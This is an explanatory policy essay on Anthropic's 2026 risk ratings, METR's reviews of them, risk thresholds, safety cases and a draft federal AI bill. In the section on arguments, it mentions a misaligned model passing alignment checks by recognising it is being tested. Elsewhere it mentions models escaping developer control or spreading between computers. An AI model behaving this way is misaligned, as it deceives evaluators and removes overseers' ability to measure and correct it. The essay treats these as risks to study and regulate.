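Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, AI that automates AI research, and misalignment, or models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that two of the report's four verdicts got worse, though neither rose above "low". One of the two concerned known types of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had found an eleven-month gap in a filter for dangerous requests, so its earlier verdict on these weapons had presumably relied on a safeguard that was partly missing.

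The other was the verdict on misalignment risk, which Anthropic called "very low but not negligible" early in 2026. The wording became "very low, but higher than" for earlier models by April, and "low" in August. Readers can tell that Anthropic's rating of the risk rose twice, but not by how much. Anthropic also acknowledged in August that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

People can agree on a word for a risk while having different odds in mind. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. "Low" could cover a wider range. If one reader takes it to mean one in 100 per year and another takes it to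 mean one in 100,000 (invented figures), the first would place the risk above HSE's limit of one in 5,000 for an accident that kills 50 people, and the second would place it below.

The frameworks that companies write for SB 53 are no more precise. OpenAI's, for example, sorts models into tiers by how much they help an attacker. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, complains that Anthropic's framework has no binding provisions on internal use of its models, although California's definition of catastrophic risk covers internal use. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the framework as necessary for flexibility.

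### METR's reviews

METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the misalignment verdict in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

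If a model's risk is rated "low" because its capabilities are limited, that reasoning weakens with each more capable model, whereas a rating based on good safeguards might last longer. Two reviewers who both rate the risk "low" for these different reasons can therefore disagree about how long the rating will hold.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. METR got much more access for its study of automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February report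 and expected the company to update the public version.

Outsiders can't check much of the newer study. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

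### Four arguments for "very unlikely"

Anthropic bases its misalignment verdict on eight claims. One is that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere and has gone unnoticed is "very unlikely". Four arguments support this claim, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how Anthropic trained these particular models, and an assessment of their alignment. Each argument alone supports only a judgement of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

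Four moderate arguments add up to a strong one only if they are unlikely to all be wrong for the same reason. As an example with invented figures, suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is badly misaligned. The reviewer runs four checks, each of which always clears a sound model but also clears a misaligned one half the time. If the checks are independent, a misaligned model passes all four only one time in 16, so a pass lowers the reviewer's estimate to about 1.5%. If a misaligned model passes by recognising that it is being tested, the checks may all fail together. Passing all four is then no more informative than passing one, and the estimate falls only to 11%. Anthropic lists undetected awareness of testing among the limitations of its assessment.

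Reactor engineers face the same problem with backup pumps, but they have records of pump failures. Forecasters of computer worms had two past billion-dollar cases to start from. There are no such records for AI systems catastrophically escaping human control, because it has never happened. Several smaller incidents in 2026 involved misaligned AI agents. These are useful evidence about how control can fail, but nobody knows how many such incidents to expect for each catastrophe.

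In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls the science of loss of control "nascent". Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment test may only mean that the model learned in training to do well on such tests. Cotra, who works with METR, thinks companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra would rather have outside investigators publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. The redactions in METR's November study show how hard that is when the evidence is commercially valuable.

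### Working back from a risk threshold

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung accept that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. They still recommend that companies write down how much risk would be too much and use that figure to help set capability thresholds. Companies would then base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

As an invented example, suppose a company decides that its model may add at most one attack with more than 50 deaths per 1,000 years. It assumes that people make ten attempts a year, that 1% would succeed without the model, and that one success in 20 would kill more than 50 people. If the model multiplies the success rate by R, the company needs

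10 × 0.01 × (R − 1) × 0.05 ≤ 0.001,

so R can be at most 1.2. If people make only one attempt a year, R can be as high as 3. Active Site's pooled interval for a typical laboratory task was 0.74 to 2.62, which excludes a ratio of 3 but not a ratio of 1.2. Whether that trial would have reassured the company therefore depends on a guess about the number of attackers.

The calculation puts the guess in writing, so outsiders can dispute it well before a launch, but it doesn't make the guess any better. A company that picks a capability threshold by intuition has made a similar guess without stating it. Koessler and colleagues also think regulators have the most legitimate claim to set risk thresholds, and would give those thresholds a more direct role in decisions if estimates become more reliable.

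### What the EU code asks for

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, comes closer than SB 53 to requiring an estimate. Developers who sign it agree to estimate "the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to such models. They must always assess four of these risks, including loss of control.

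But the code allows the estimates to be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". Its examples include a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros, and a single word such as "moderate" or "critical". Anthropic's "low" would therefore be in an acceptable format.

The code also requires developers to explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. For the four risks, they have to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They may add risk estimates to the tiers but don't have to. They must allow a safety margin for uncertainty and may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

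This is a stronger commitment than California's, because SB 53 doesn't stop a developer from releasing a model that it considers dangerous. The code doesn't specify what level of risk is acceptable, so two companies could set very different limits. But developers have to justify their decision in a report to the EU's AI Office and describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For example, a developer that argues the risk is acceptable because its model's capabilities are limited should be able to describe the capability that would invalidate that argument.

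### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have long asked for safety cases from operators of hazardous installations such as offshore oil platforms. The operator has to make the argument, and the regulator looks for weaknesses in it.

*Safety Cases* (Joshua Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments that an AI developer could make: that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop the model if it tried, that the model is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic was close to the first of these. Anthropic's case also relies on controls and on evidence that its models are trustworthy, where METR found the report least convincing.

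A safety case can include probabilities, but it doesn't need a single overall figure. Its main advantage is that a reviewer can challenge one step at a time. If an argument depends on monitoring, for instance, the reviewer can ask how often the monitoring misses planted examples of bad behaviour.

Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who wrote it had missed the danger. Many of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had been in service for 30 years. AI developers have no comparable record to make them complacent, but they are under pressure to meet launch dates, and a company that has already decided to release a model has a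 strong incentive to accept its own safety argument.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Safety cases put the burden of proof on the developer, whereas Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, puts it on the government. According to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only if the risk was "foreseeable and imminent" and involved more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.

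Independent evaluators, whom the developer could pay, would assess the company and its models. An evaluator who found such a risk would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. Commerce would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to stop the release, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). No other federal agency could suspend the model.

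Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings, and that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator.

The draft takes its harm threshold from California's SB 53 but changes the condition on likelihood. SB 53 covers "foreseeable and material" risks, where "material" describes how significant a risk is. The draft replaces "material" with "imminent", which describes how soon the harm might happen. Of the three quantities in a risk threshold, the draft therefore specifies the size of the harm and gives a vague time limit, but no probability, so the judge would have to supply one.

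### What could persuade a judge?

Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. If Commerce had to show that a catastrophe itself was more likely than not, even the most alarming forecasts would fall short. Cybersecurity experts in Halstead and Righetti's survey gave a median 41% chance of a worm causing $10 billion in damage within a year, even assuming that anyone could use a highly capable model without safeguards.

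The draft could also mean that Commerce must show only that a serious risk probably exists. A judge who read it that way would still have to decide how large a chance of catastrophe is enough. One approach is to compare costs. Let p be the chance that releasing the model leads to a catastrophe, L the loss if it does, and C the benefits lost by blocking the release. If a block would remove the risk entirely, it is worthwhile when

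p > C / L.

If blocking a model would cost $200 million and a catastrophe would cost $10 billion (invented figures), a 2% chance of catastrophe is enough to justify the block. A judge who required a chance above 50% would let through risks up to 25 times as large. The probability needed to justify a block falls as the possible loss grows, but the draft's test is the same for a $1 billion attack and a $1 trillion attack.

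A judge could also reasonably find that no harm was "imminent" on a model's release day, because an attacker who got help from the model that day might need months or years to use that help. Yet if the developer publishes the model's weights, release day may be the last chance to prevent the harm.

American workplace safety law has a better way to decide without a reliable number. Under section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, a court can stop work if a danger could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious harm immediately, or before ordinary enforcement could remove it. The test depends on whether there is still time to act, and a danger to one worker is enough.

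The draft's test is most likely to be met by evidence of particular events, such as a criminal group stealing a model's weights and choosing a target, or a model already spreading between computers outside its developer's control. Evaluators will rarely have such evidence before a model is released. They can show that the model broke into a simulated network in every run, but they would need intelligence about attackers to show that somebody is about to use the model against a real network.

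### The dispute over the burden of proof

Critics mostly objected to how hard the power would be to use. Calvin noted that the draft would require the judge to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public, but doesn't mention the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would presumably consider that harm anyway, since the government's petition would be about it, but the wording does weigh against a block. Hashim also objects that evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) expects evaluators to compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.

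*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace or chemical dangers, and agreed that the bar mustn't be too high for the power to be used when needed. He pointed out that the thresholds came from California law and didn't shield companies from liability, but thought it was probably time to re-evaluate them. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the draft bill's limits on state laws.

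Mowshowitz thinks the comparison with workplace safety fails because a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He would have the government stop a model first and argue about it afterwards, and notes that even under the workplace law, officials can get a temporary order without notifying the employer. The Commerce Department did something similar without a numeric test in June 2026, when it temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler cited national security and called the restrictions a step towards objective standards.

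Anthropic objected at the time that a power to block models should be part of a legal process "grounded in technical facts", according to S&P Global. That objection is the best argument for something like the draft, because a government that can block a model without a published test can also do so for bad reasons, and a court would at least make it explain its decision. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, argues that an enforceable test is far more useful than voluntary principles, and that a threshold for blocking a model doesn't imply that smaller harms are acceptable. But Neely is wary of letting a company write the test that will apply to it, and expects the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent" to matter more than the headline figures.

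Anthropic's June framework sounded stricter than its October draft. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compares the June framework to aviation regulation, with a government that could block or reverse deployments that failed its tests. An aircraft manufacturer has to show that a new design meets the rules before it can carry passengers, whereas under the October draft a model could go on sale unless the government won in court.

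METR's October review shows how much it matters who bears the burden of proof. The review found that the risk was probably low, but that the evidence against misalignment was far from adequate. On that evidence, a developer that had to prove its model safe might fail, while a government that had to prove a catastrophe was imminent would certainly fail.

| Rule | What someone has to show | Who has to show it | If the evidence is inconclusive |
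|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | An imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Commerce Department | The release goes ahead |
| EU code of practice | That the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin | Developer | The developer shouldn't proceed |
| Anthropic's safeguards policy in 2025 | That the model lacks a dangerous capability | Developer | The model gets stricter safeguards |

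### Rules that trigger on capability alone

Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, includes a rule that doesn't require an estimate of casualties. AI Governance Tracker's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The developers added these safeguards without having to show that an attack was likely.

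A rule that requires developers to rule out a capability still works when testers run out of hard tests. In June 2026, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on what the model could do (METR, 2026). Under such a rule, that result would be a reason for caution, but it would prove almost nothing in a hearing on whether 50 people were in imminent danger.

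Capability rules have a drawback: they also restrict models that would never hurt anybody. How much this matters depends on what the rule requires. If it requires only a better filter or tighter security, C in the formula above is small, and a low probability of catastrophe is enough to justify the requirement. A ban on release is harder to justify on a low probability, because the lost benefits could be very large. A regulator could reasonably require safeguards when a model crosses a capability threshold, but ask for more evidence before blocking its release.

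Lawmakers can also combine capability evaluations with a simpler test. LawAI recommended to California's working group using computing power as a first filter for which models a policy covers, and capability evaluations to complement it. A company knows how much computing power it has used, so few developers could dispute whether their models met the first test.

They could dispute whether a model had a particular capability. Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new chemical and biological weapons in the same August report that assessed its models. A company may have good reasons to update its thresholds as the science improves, but if it sets them itself, it can also move them when a model gets close. A regulator could prevent this by setting the thresholds, though it would need enough expertise to keep them current. The Institute for Security and Technology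 found that under OpenAI's proposal for federal oversight, policymakers would still have to define the thresholds and build the institutions to assess models against them.
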